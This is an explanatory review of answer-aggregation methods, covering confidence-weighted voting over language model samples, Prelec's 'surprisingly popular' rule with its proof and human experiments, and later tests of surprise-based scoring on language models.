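Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on about 17,000 questions from two sets of maths problems, a broad academic test and a collection of reasoning tasks. The table shows averages. The second column is based on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and shows how often the correct response had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%.

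| Confidence score | Correct response ranked higher | Relative accuracy gain, 10 samples | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

P(True) almost halved the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, but raised accuracy only slightly. A relative gain of 1.1% would take a model from 70% to 70.8%. The gain was largest on the harder maths set (2.0%) and smallest on GSM8K (0.6%).

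In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) later tested seven weighting methods on eight open models and five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

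The two results differ less than they seem to. Althoubi's 1,171 questions were too few to reliably detect a gain of under one percentage point, and the average differences slightly favoured weighting. Both experiments suggest that confidence weights rarely change the winning answer. Weighting may be worth using to reduce the number of samples needed, but it is unlikely to recover many correct minority answers.

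Althoubi also showed that the meaning of a confidence score can depend on how the model is used. In a score that combined the final answer's probability with five other signals, a higher probability indicated that the answer was more likely to be correct when Qwen3-8B answered without a chain of reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when it reasoned first. This may be because the reasoning commits the model to an answer, right or wrong, before the model writes it.

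The same comparison tested whether reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. On one set of 500 maths problems, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from an average of 37% to 14%. Modern reasoning models may therefore produce fewer wrong majorities, but those that remain are harder to overturn.

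More aggressive methods discard samples before the vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores each chain by the model's confidence in its tokens, and can keep only the most confident 10% for a weighted vote. This can let a confident minority win, but it leaves far fewer votes to cancel out errors. Its experiments started with 512 chains per question, so about 51 remained. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) started with 128, so about 13 remained, and reports weaker results from this strict filtering. Without filtering, these confidence weights changed the majority answers only marginally.

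Weighting votes by scores from a separately trained model can make voting less accurate than using no weights. In experiments by Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, weighting by a 72-billion-parameter model's scores lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 45.9% to 38.5%. The scores helped only when the answers were weak to begin with, raising accuracy from 15.4% to 18.8% when Qwen3-1.7B answered without its reasoning mode.

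Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, limits weighted votes too. With 16 samples, Ma and Zhang's votes were right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases.

### Results on factual questions

Evidence on factual questions is scarcer and less favourable to voting. Chen and colleagues found in a fact-checking test that more samples can lower accuracy, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain from voting on questions of truthfulness. Most tests of confidence weights use problems that need at least some reasoning.

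Strong agreement can also mislead on knowledge-heavy questions. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ding (2026) that took 50 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions need both knowledge and reasoning. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure is uncertain because students ran the tests separately and didn't record the exact model versions. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options, since shuffling them lowered majority accuracy from 50% to 29%.

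Confidence scores may work better on reasoning problems because faulty reasoning produces visible signs in the response. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two people look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without seeing the model's confidence scores. They found such signs in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Missing calculations appeared in 22% of the low-confidence responses but only 2% of the high-confidence ones. Another common sign was a result that matched none of the answer options.

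The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis involves no calculation that the model could check. To give it a low P(True), the model must use knowledge that contradicts the misconception, but the training that made the model likely to repeat the misconception may also make the model rate it as true.

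## The surprisingly popular rule in human crowds

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't recover the correct answer when a wrong majority is as confident as the correct minority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person to vote and then predict what percentage of the others will vote each way. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer whose actual vote share most exceeds its predicted share. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule with people, and researchers have since tried it, and an inverse of it, on language models.

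The main example is the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Yes-voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and no-voters expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

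*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) works through a similar question from the same experiments, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. The rule averages all the predictions together, so a no-voter who expects 10% of people to agree with them counts as predicting 90% yes. The average prediction was 89% yes, but only 68% of people said yes, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Olympia.

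### The two-world model

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. In one, the claim about Philadelphia is false and 60% of people vote yes; in the other, it is true and 90% vote yes. The majority votes yes in both worlds, so we can't use the majority answer to determine which world is the actual one. People know both percentages but not which world they are in. Each person's private evidence works like one toss of a biased coin, which comes up yes 60% of the time in the first world and 90% in the second.

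Suppose people consider the two worlds equally likely before they see their own evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone whose coin comes up yes gives the claim a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% and votes yes. Someone whose coin comes up no gives it 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% and votes no.

Each person then predicts the vote by averaging over the two worlds:

- A yes-voter predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes.
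- A no-voter predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% yes.

The average prediction depends on how many people of each kind there are, and so on which world is real.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 60% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2% | 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 66% = 76.8% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

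The actual vote differs by 30 points between the worlds, but the average prediction differs by less than four, because people have to hedge between the two possible results when they predict.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for any question with two answers. The average prediction underestimates the correct answer's share of the vote unless everyone votes for that answer.

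Let s be the share that the correct answer gets in the real world, and c the share it would get if it were wrong. The first step shows that s is larger than c. People vote for an answer only when their evidence makes it probable enough, so a vote for an answer is evidence in its favour, and such votes are more common in the world where the answer is correct. The second step concerns the predictions. Someone who gives the correct answer probability r predicts that its share will be

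r × s + (1 − r) × c = s − (1 − r)(s − c)

Anyone who is less than certain predicts less than s, so the average prediction is also below s. For "no" on the Philadelphia question, s is 40%, c is 10%, and the average prediction is 26.8%.

The proof relies on several assumptions about the crowd:

- Everyone starts with the same prior probability for each answer, based on what is common knowledge.
- Everyone knows how often each kind of private evidence turns up in each possible world.
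- People's private evidence differs, and each person's evidence is an independent draw from the real world's distribution.
- People update by Bayes' rule, vote by a common cutoff (such as 50%), calculate their predictions correctly and report both honestly.
- The crowd is infinitely large, so chance doesn't affect the vote shares.

Even under these assumptions, the rule finds the answer best supported by the crowd's evidence, and that answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

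The rule can work even if people don't meet every assumption exactly. Suppose they find it too hard to average over the two worlds and just predict the vote in the world they think more likely. Yes-voters then predict 90% and no-voters 60%. The average prediction is 78% if the claim is false and 87% if it is true, so the rule is right in both worlds. Other people may have no idea how the rest will vote and say 50%, which pulls the result towards the majority answer. If everyone else does average over the two worlds, and both camps are equally likely to say 50%, the rule stays correct in the false world until about 57% of people say it. If everyone says 50%, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

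Dishonest predictions are a greater danger, because a person can make an answer look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a scoring scheme from 2004, discourages this. It rewards people for accurate predictions and scores each person's answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Under the scheme's assumptions, people maximize their score by being honest.

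### Why confidence can't replace the predictions

Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, even with an infinite crowd of perfect reasoners. They show this by modeling the Philadelphia question and a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
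| Yes votes if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes-voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no-voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers are opposite, so a method that uses only those numbers must get one wrong. But the predictions fall on opposite sides of the actual 67%.

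The general proof uses the same idea. For any set of votes and confidence levels, and for each possible answer, it constructs a prior and a pattern of evidence that would produce that exact set if that answer were correct. So no method that uses only votes and confidence levels can guarantee the correct answer, though weighting votes by confidence may still do better than a plain vote on average. In the survey, yes-voters and no-voters on the Philadelphia question were about equally confident, so weighting their votes by confidence left the wrong majority in place.

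### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question.

| Questions | Participants | Result compared with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 state capitals, in three separate surveys | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people at MIT | 48% fewer errors |
| 80 true-or-false trivia statements | 39 online workers | 14% fewer errors |
| 80 skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | Better, but not statistically significant |
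| 90 artworks, priced above or below $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students, surveyed separately | Better in both groups |

Across all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also agreed most with the truth in every survey, after correcting for chance agreement. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* notes that the dermatologists' result wasn't significant and suggests this was because they were all experts, so their knowledge varied less.

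The capitals were nearly ideal for the rule. Every statement named the state's largest city as its capital, which is true for only 17 of the 50 states. People who knew the right answer could guess that others would mistake the largest city for the capital. People who voted "true" predicted on average that 73% would do the same, while those who voted "false" predicted 49%.

On the trivia questions, those predictions were 59% and 45%. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of items in the other surveys. The rule therefore had few chances to overturn a majority, even though Prelec and colleagues had chosen the statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them.

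The art prices show how widely shared knowledge can mislead a vote. Most people assume that expensive artworks are rare, so they guess low when they don't recognize a piece. That is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority vote was above $30,000 only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

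Small studies can miss the rule's advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 surveys of 50 questions, each with 30 ideal respondents. The rule was significantly better than a majority vote in only 392 of the surveys, because majorities were already right 86% of the time. It was never significantly worse, but the simulated respondents satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which real respondents may not.

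### Later tests on factual questions

*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) repeated the capitals survey with 89 people. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) later compared several rules on those answers. The majority was wrong on 24 of the 50 statements, compared with seven for the surprisingly popular rule. But the rule did slightly worse on the 17 states whose largest city is the capital, getting one wrong while the majority got them all right.

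Martinie, Wilkening and Howe also built a broader set of 500 true-or-false statements from school science. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (2020) describes how 459 people each judged 100 statements, spread over five levels of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues counted 114 wrong majorities and 81 errors by the surprisingly popular rule, a reduction of 29%. On the 100 easiest statements, however, the rule made four errors and the majority three. Choosing the answer whose supporters were more confident gave 90 errors on the full set, so confidence was useful here, although it is not guaranteed to be.

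Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to explain, which is to take the answer of whichever group of voters better predicted the crowd's average opinion. It works in the two-world model. When the claim is false, the no-voters' prediction of 66% is closer to the actual 60% than the yes-voters' 78%. When the claim is true, the yes-voters' prediction is closer to the actual 90%. The version they tested uses average probability estimates instead of vote shares. It made two errors on the capitals and 79 on the science statements, so it was clearly better than the surprisingly popular rule only on the capitals.

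Wilkening and colleagues found a different weakness in the original rule, which doesn't always give more weight to people with better evidence. Their version combines confidence with predictions, and it outperformed the original across 500 questions.

### Tests on forecasts

The results are much weaker for events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues asked online workers to predict all 256 regular-season National Football League (NFL) games in 2017–18. Using only the people who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 each week, they initially reported 174 correct predictions for the surprisingly popular rule and 172.5 for the majority, counting ties as half. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* fixed a coding error and reduced the rule's score to 170, slightly below the majority's.

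The rule changed many predictions but had almost no net effect. It was right on 41 games where the majority was wrong or tied, and wrong on 39 where the majority was right. In one of its mistakes, 22% of people picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while the average prediction of that share was 20%. The rule therefore gave the Browns as the answer, but the Steelers won. In a crowd of at most 33 people, that two-point gap is less than one person's vote.

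In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further tests and published their analysis plans in advance. They also used quizzes to identify people who knew the subject.

| Events | Crowd | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 NFL games | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| 216 NFL games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 127.5 | 130 |
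| 110 US election races | All online workers | 87 | 88 |
| 110 US election races | Self-rated experts | 85 | 79 |
| 110 US election races | Perfect scores on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans, with some students | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule gained 12.5 correct predictions across 791 events, or 1.6 percentage points, with the more knowledgeable crowds (the quiz-tested groups and the basketball sample). Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They suggest that expertise may matter more for forecasts than for facts such as state capitals, because the rule depends on people who know both the likely outcome and what others believe about it.

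### When no informed minority exists

*Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2017) gives a simple example of the rule failing. Suppose Australia secretly moves its capital from Canberra to Melbourne and nobody in the crowd finds out. The few people who vote for Melbourne are confused, and there would be just as many of them if the move had never happened. In the theorem's terms, s equals c, so there is no reason to expect the correct answer to be more popular than predicted.

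The rule can also fail when people misjudge what others believe. In Armstrong's second example, a misleading news story makes everyone think that other, more gullible people will start to believe that Canberra is the capital. Nobody changes their own vote, but they predict more votes for Canberra. Canberra, the correct answer, may then be no more popular than people expect.

The rule can also select a wrong minority answer. A reader of Armstrong's post asked what would happen with the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" If 8% of people say yes and predict 10% yes, while the other 92% predict 3% yes, the average prediction is about 3.6%. "Yes" then gets more than twice its predicted share, so the rule selects it. Armstrong replied that this wouldn't happen if most people knew how common the belief was. But the rule can't distinguish a group with special knowledge from a mistaken group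 whose size everyone else underestimates.

Prelec told Scientific American that minorities can be badly wrong, but that people with more knowledge often know that others don't share it. That is plausible for state capitals, but believers in a conspiracy theory may also know that most people disagree with them.

### More than two answers

When a question has two possible answers, one answer's share of the votes exceeds its predicted share by exactly as much as the other's falls short. With three or more answers, several can exceed their predicted shares at once, and the correct one may not do so by the largest margin.

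In a made-up question about Australia's capital, people consider the three options equally likely beforehand. The table shows how they would vote in each possible world.

| If the capital is | Vote Sydney | Vote Melbourne | Vote Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| Melbourne | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Canberra | 58% | 30% | 12% |

The capital is Canberra, so the last row gives the actual votes. If people reason as in the two-world model, subtracting the average prediction from the actual share favours Sydney.

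| | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Average predicted share | 49.0% | 43.4% | 7.6% |
| Difference in points | +9.0 | −13.4 | +4.4 |
| Prediction-normalized vote | 1.24 | 0.65 | 1.64 |

Prelec and colleagues therefore use the score in the last row, the prediction-normalized vote. For answer k it is

V(k) = f(k) × Σ_i g(i | k) / g(k | i)

Here f(k) is the actual share of votes for k, and g(i | k) is the average share that people who voted for k predict for answer i. The sum includes the term for k itself, which equals 1. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals 1 divided by k's expected vote share, which is its average share across the possible worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities. V(k) is therefore the actual share divided by the expected share. For Canberra, the expected share is (5 + 5 + 12) / 3 = 7.3%, so V is 12 / 7.3, or about 1.64.

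An answer's score is also proportional to the probability that its voters give to the correct answer, though calculating the score doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. The rule therefore selects the answer whose voters give the correct answer the highest probability. This selects the correct answer if there is one kind of private evidence for each answer, and if people who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than other voters do.

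Prelec and colleagues show how the second condition can fail. Suppose that people who vote for the first answer give it a 40% probability, while people who vote for the second give the first answer 45% and the second 55%. If the first answer is correct, the second group gives the correct answer a higher probability than the first group does, so the method wrongly picks the second answer.

The score is also sensitive to errors in the predicted shares of rare answers, because it divides by those shares. If the Sydney and Melbourne voters had each predicted four percentage points more for Canberra and four fewer for their own city, Sydney would have won.

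If people also state a probability for every answer, it is sometimes possible to find the correct one even when nobody votes for it. Prelec and colleagues imagine three equally likely coins: one favours heads two to one, one favours tails two to one, and one is fair. Each person sees one toss and votes for the coin that best matches it, so nobody votes for the fair coin. Combining people's probabilities with their predictions of others' votes shows how often each coin should land heads. If half the people report heads, the coin must be the fair one.

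Asking people to predict a percentage for every possible answer soon becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) studied questions that ask people to rank four items, which can be ordered in 24 ways. They asked for simpler predictions, such as which item most others would put first, and applied the two-answer rule to each pair of items. In an experiment with 720 people and questions about geography, films and art, this method recovered the true order better than conventional voting rules that ignored the predictions.

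Open-ended questions are harder still, because people can't predict votes for answers they haven't thought of. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) presents a related method that ranks answers by how sophisticated the people who gave them appear to be. In four studies, its top-ranked answers were much more accurate than the most common ones. On one question, 74 people gave the most common answer and only three gave the correct one, which the method ranked first.

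## Surprise scoring with language models

When researchers apply the surprisingly popular rule to a language model, the votes are samples, and the prediction has to come from the model or from a stand-in for it. The results have been much weaker than with people. One likely reason is that all the samples from one model draw on the same knowledge.

### Asking for the vote share

The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask for it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed a model the question and asked what percentages of language models would answer yes and no. They asked for votes and predictions in separate conversations. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had the model give both in one response and asked it to predict how people, rather than models, would answer.

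*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three ways to get a model's estimate of how people would answer: asking it to state percentages, reading the probability it gives to each option's token, or having it write out a string of 30 simulated answers and counting them. The paper uses stated percentages because earlier research found them the most accurate of the three. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly found that most general-purpose models came closer to the real distribution of human answers when they stated it than when researchers sampled answers from them.

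### Why samples are not a crowd

Prelec and colleagues' theorem assumes that voters have seen different evidence. On the question about cracking your knuckles, the samples that answer "arthritis" and those that answer "no particular harm" come from the same weights and the same prompt. They differ only because of random sampling, which adds no evidence about the effects of knuckle cracking.

If the model also predicts its own votes accurately, the rule's choice is close to a coin toss. Suppose the question has only those two answers, the model answers arthritis 70% of the time, and every sample predicts 70%. In a pool of 20 samples, arthritis gets more than its predicted share 42% of the time, less 39% of the time, and exactly 70% the rest of the time. These odds would be the same if arthritis were the correct answer. A larger pool makes the gap between the actual and predicted shares smaller,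 but chance still determines whether it is positive or negative.

Mytsyk and colleagues reply that the weights and the prompt fix the vote shares, but the model can't compute them while generating a single response, because that would mean averaging over everything it might have written. It has to estimate them in each response, and it can use its own answer as evidence of what the other answers will be.

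This rescues the gap from being pure noise, but it doesn't connect the gap to the truth. Suppose the model expects arthritis to get a share m of the votes, and holds that expectation about as firmly as if it had already seen n votes. (Formally, its uncertainty follows a beta distribution.) A response that has just answered arthritis predicts (nm + 1) / (n + 1), and any other response predicts nm / (n + 1). If the actual share is w, the average prediction is (nm + w) / (n + 1), and the gap is

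w − (nm + w) / (n + 1) = (w − m) × n / (n + 1)

The rule picks "arthritis" when the model gives that answer more often than it predicted, and "no harm" when the model gives "arthritis" less often than it predicted. If w is 70%, the rule is right when m is 90% and wrong when m is 50%. Asking for predictions in a separate conversation, before the model has answered, changes the size of the gap between w and m but not its sign.

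The rule's result therefore depends on where the expectation comes from. A model that overestimates agreement on every question would make the rule reject every majority, including the correct ones. Underestimating agreement may be more common. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer opinion-survey questions as a particular person, 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. For 57 of the combinations, all 50 responses were the same. If a model predicts 70% for arthritis and then gives that answer 98% of the time, arthritis counts as surprisingly popular and the rule returns the majority answer.

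Asking the model how people would answer bases the expected vote shares on something other than the model's own votes. A model might answer arthritis in 70% of its samples but correctly predict that 85% of people believe the myth, so the rule picks the correct answer. The rule can fail when people are more reliable than the model. If 97% of people know a fact and the model gets it right in 90% of samples, the rule overturns a correct majority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked about language models, and Mytsyk and colleagues used the human predictions only as part of a training reward, so neither experiment shows how well this version selects answers.

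### A test on four sets of questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the fullest test of the original rule on language models. They used five open models, from Gemma-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. All the questions had two possible answers:

- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
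- 100 everyday scenarios from Com2Sense, which either make sense or don't
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, which the researchers collected themselves

For each question, they took 25 votes from each model, plus 25 predictions of the vote and 25 answers with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They then compared five rules: taking the majority vote, taking the surprisingly popular answer, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by predicted popularity. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1, averaged over the models. The Com2Sense averages cover four models because the results for that dataset don't include Gemma.

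| Questions | Single sample | Majority | Most confident | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20% | 19% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 19% |
| BoolQ | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Com2Sense | 64% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Forecasts | 51% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 50% |

No rule is reliably better than the others or than a single sample. The uncertainty is also large, as the results for Qwen3-235B show. The brackets give 95% intervals.

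| Questions | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.2% (8.6–34.3) | 25.4% (11.4–40.0) |
| BoolQ | 69.9% (61–78) | 72.1% (62–81) |
| Com2Sense | 77.1% (69–85) | 75.3% (67–84) |
| Forecasts | 52.1% (42–61) | 52.0% (42–62) |

Across all 19 combinations of model and question set, the surprisingly popular rule scored at most 6.1 points above the majority and at most 2.3 points below it, and the intervals always overlapped. These results rule out gains close to those the rule made on state capitals. There could still be a smaller real difference, which a question-by-question comparison would be more likely to detect because both rules were tested on the same questions.

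Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the votes of all five models, giving 125 per question, and again found no rule that consistently beat the majority. The rules failed most clearly on the forecasts, where all of them were close to 50%. This is limited evidence against the rules, because the models may have had no useful information about the events, which would leave no informed minority to find.

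Predicted vote shares correlated strongly with actual ones, while the models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. This roughly fits the argument about shared knowledge, in which accurate predictions leave little except noise in the gap between actual and predicted shares. How the gap related to the correct answer also varied across question sets. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's pick gave 80% accuracy, though a reversed rule will look good on any set of questions that models mostly get wrong. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

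Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the majority answer on 0.4% of questions for Gemma-3-4B and on 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, the least stable model.

### Problems with the results

The conclusion is plausible, but some of the supporting results are weak. With only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-235B's gain of five percentage points there amounts to about two questions.

The paper also contradicts itself about these questions. In an appendix, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that the surprisingly popular rule "yields large gains" on Humanity's Last Exam and lowers accuracy on BoolQ. But in their tables, the rule's average accuracy across the models is within half a point of the majority's on both sets, and in the main text they describe the surprise signal on Humanity's Last Exam as pointing away from the truth. The tables are more reliable than the appendix's description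 because they contain the actual results.

The Com2Sense results are harder to explain. Single samples from Qwen3-32B were right 51.7% of the time, but its majority answer was right only 28.3% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 62.5% to 38.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 65.0% to 41.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Voting can lower accuracy this much only if the correct answer often gets just under half the votes. Even if all of GPT-OSS-120B's samples were right on the questions its majority got right, about 40% of its samples on the remaining questions must have been right too.

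Votes that close should be unstable. If 40% of samples are right, two separate pools of 25 will have different majorities about a quarter of the time. But the majority changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of the Com2Sense cases. The two sets of figures seem inconsistent. The program may have misread the answers, since it searched each reply for the words "true" and "false" and counted ties as "false". Whatever the cause, the rule's three most consistent gains, of 4.5 to 6.1 points, come from these three models, so they are weak evidence for it.

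### Dividing by a prior probability

An older result looks far more encouraging. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, replaced both votes and predictions with token probabilities. The score of a response r to a question q is

score = P(r given q) / P(r given "?")

The numerator is the probability the model assigns to the response after the full question. The denominator is the probability it assigns to the same response after only a question mark. This serves as a prior, measuring how likely the model is to produce those words without the question. The method picks the response with the highest ratio.

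Goel illustrates the idea with the question of which city has the headquarters of the Dutch government. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is bigger and more familiar. The prior could also come from a less specific question, such as which city in the Netherlands has the headquarters of Z. The calculation below uses made-up probabilities.

| | After the full question | After the stripped-down question | Ratio |
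|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| The Hague | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |

Amsterdam is the more likely answer, but mentioning the government makes it less likely than before and The Hague much more likely. The same pattern appeared in the state capitals survey.

Goel tested the score on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, using GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 without fine-tuning. The method chose from the answers listed in the benchmark, not from answers the models wrote. Each question has an average of 7.6 listed answers, about 3.5 of them correct, so picking at random would be right roughly 46% of the time.

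| Model | Highest probability | Highest probability, adjusted for length | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 37% | 51% | 58% |

Goel attributes the headline gain of 24 percentage points to the 70B model, but the paper's table shows that gain for the 7B model, which went from 34% to 58%. The 70B model gained 21 points.

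Much of that gain comes from correcting for length rather than from measuring surprise. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses nearly always have lower probabilities. Choosing the most probable response therefore favours short answers, whether or not they are true. Dividing by the prior largely removes this bias, since a long response also has a low probability after a bare question mark. Adjusting only for length took the 7B model to 54%. The ratio scored four points higher than that, and it beat the length adjustment by four points for the 13B model and seven for the 70B. Most of the gain seems to come from the prior itself only with the GPT-2 models, where adjusting for length barely helped.

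The score did badly in several categories where the benchmark's correct answer is often "I have no comment." With LLaMA-2 13B, accuracy fell from 100% to 17% in the Misinformation category, and from 88% to 19% on questions that depend on the current time. "I have no comment" can follow almost any question, so it is fairly likely even after a bare question mark, and dividing by that probability gives it a low score. A specific false claim is very unlikely without its question, so it gets a high score. Goel suggests falling back on "no comment" when no answer has a high enough probability or ratio, but didn't test this.

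The same weakness could affect popular misconceptions. "Arthritis" is a likely answer to a question about cracking your knuckles but unlikely after a bare question mark, so the ratio could easily favour it over a general answer such as "nothing happens". The score should help most when the wrong answer is one people would give to many similar questions, as with Amsterdam. Results in TruthfulQA's misconceptions category were better than this suggests, with LLaMA-2 13B going from 29% to 70%. Goel doesn't give the length-adjusted results by category, though, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the prior.

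Goel also checked whether the score lowered accuracy on two ordinary tests of common sense. With the score, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 77% to 85% at choosing the right ending for a story and stayed at 88% at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. The largest loss for any model on either test was one point.

The score requires token probabilities. Goel didn't test it on a pool of sampled answers, which would contain several wordings of each answer and so require a rule for combining their scores.

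### Predicting votes from other questions

Ordinary classifiers, such as spam filters, don't predict what other classifiers will output. Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained extra models to make those predictions. They took 15 classifiers and, for every training example, recorded what fraction of the other 14 agreed with each one. They then trained regression models for each classifier to predict that fraction from the example's features. On a new example, the average of these predictions gives the expected vote for each label, and the method picks the label whose actual vote exceeds its expected vote by the most.

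They also tried a more direct method, training a single classifier to recognize examples where the majority is wrong and switching to the minority answer on those. Training this classifier requires the correct labels of the training examples, while the regression models need only the classifiers' votes.

Both methods corrected some majority votes, mostly where the 15 classifiers were closely divided, but had only a small effect on overall accuracy. On a breast cancer data set, the version with predicted votes was 96.1% accurate, compared with 95.1% for standard ways of combining classifiers, a difference of about three test cases. The direct version was 94.0% accurate. Luo and Liu (2023) later extended the approach to training with partly labeled data.

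The one advantage of the regression models over asking a language model is that they learn from recorded votes which features of an example divide the classifiers, so their expectation is specific to each example. Applying this to language models would require a record of a model's votes on many similar questions.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used such a record for groups of language models, but their method discarded what was specific to each question. They counted, across a whole data set, how often one model chose each option when another model chose A, B and so on. Because the options were in random order, these counts show only how often the models agree, and can't show, for example, that Amsterdam is a more tempting answer than The Hague.

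In a simple case, equally accurate models choose between two options, and any two models agree with probability a. If a share v of the models votes for an option, the surprisingly popular rule predicts a share of av + (1 − a)(1 − v) for that option. Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse rule, which calculates the prediction as if every model had voted the other way. Under each rule, the option's actual share exceeds its predicted share by the following amount.

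| Rule | Benchmark for the vote share | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2 | (2v − 1) × 1/2 |
| Surprisingly popular | av + (1 − a)(1 − v) | (2v − 1) × (1 − a) |
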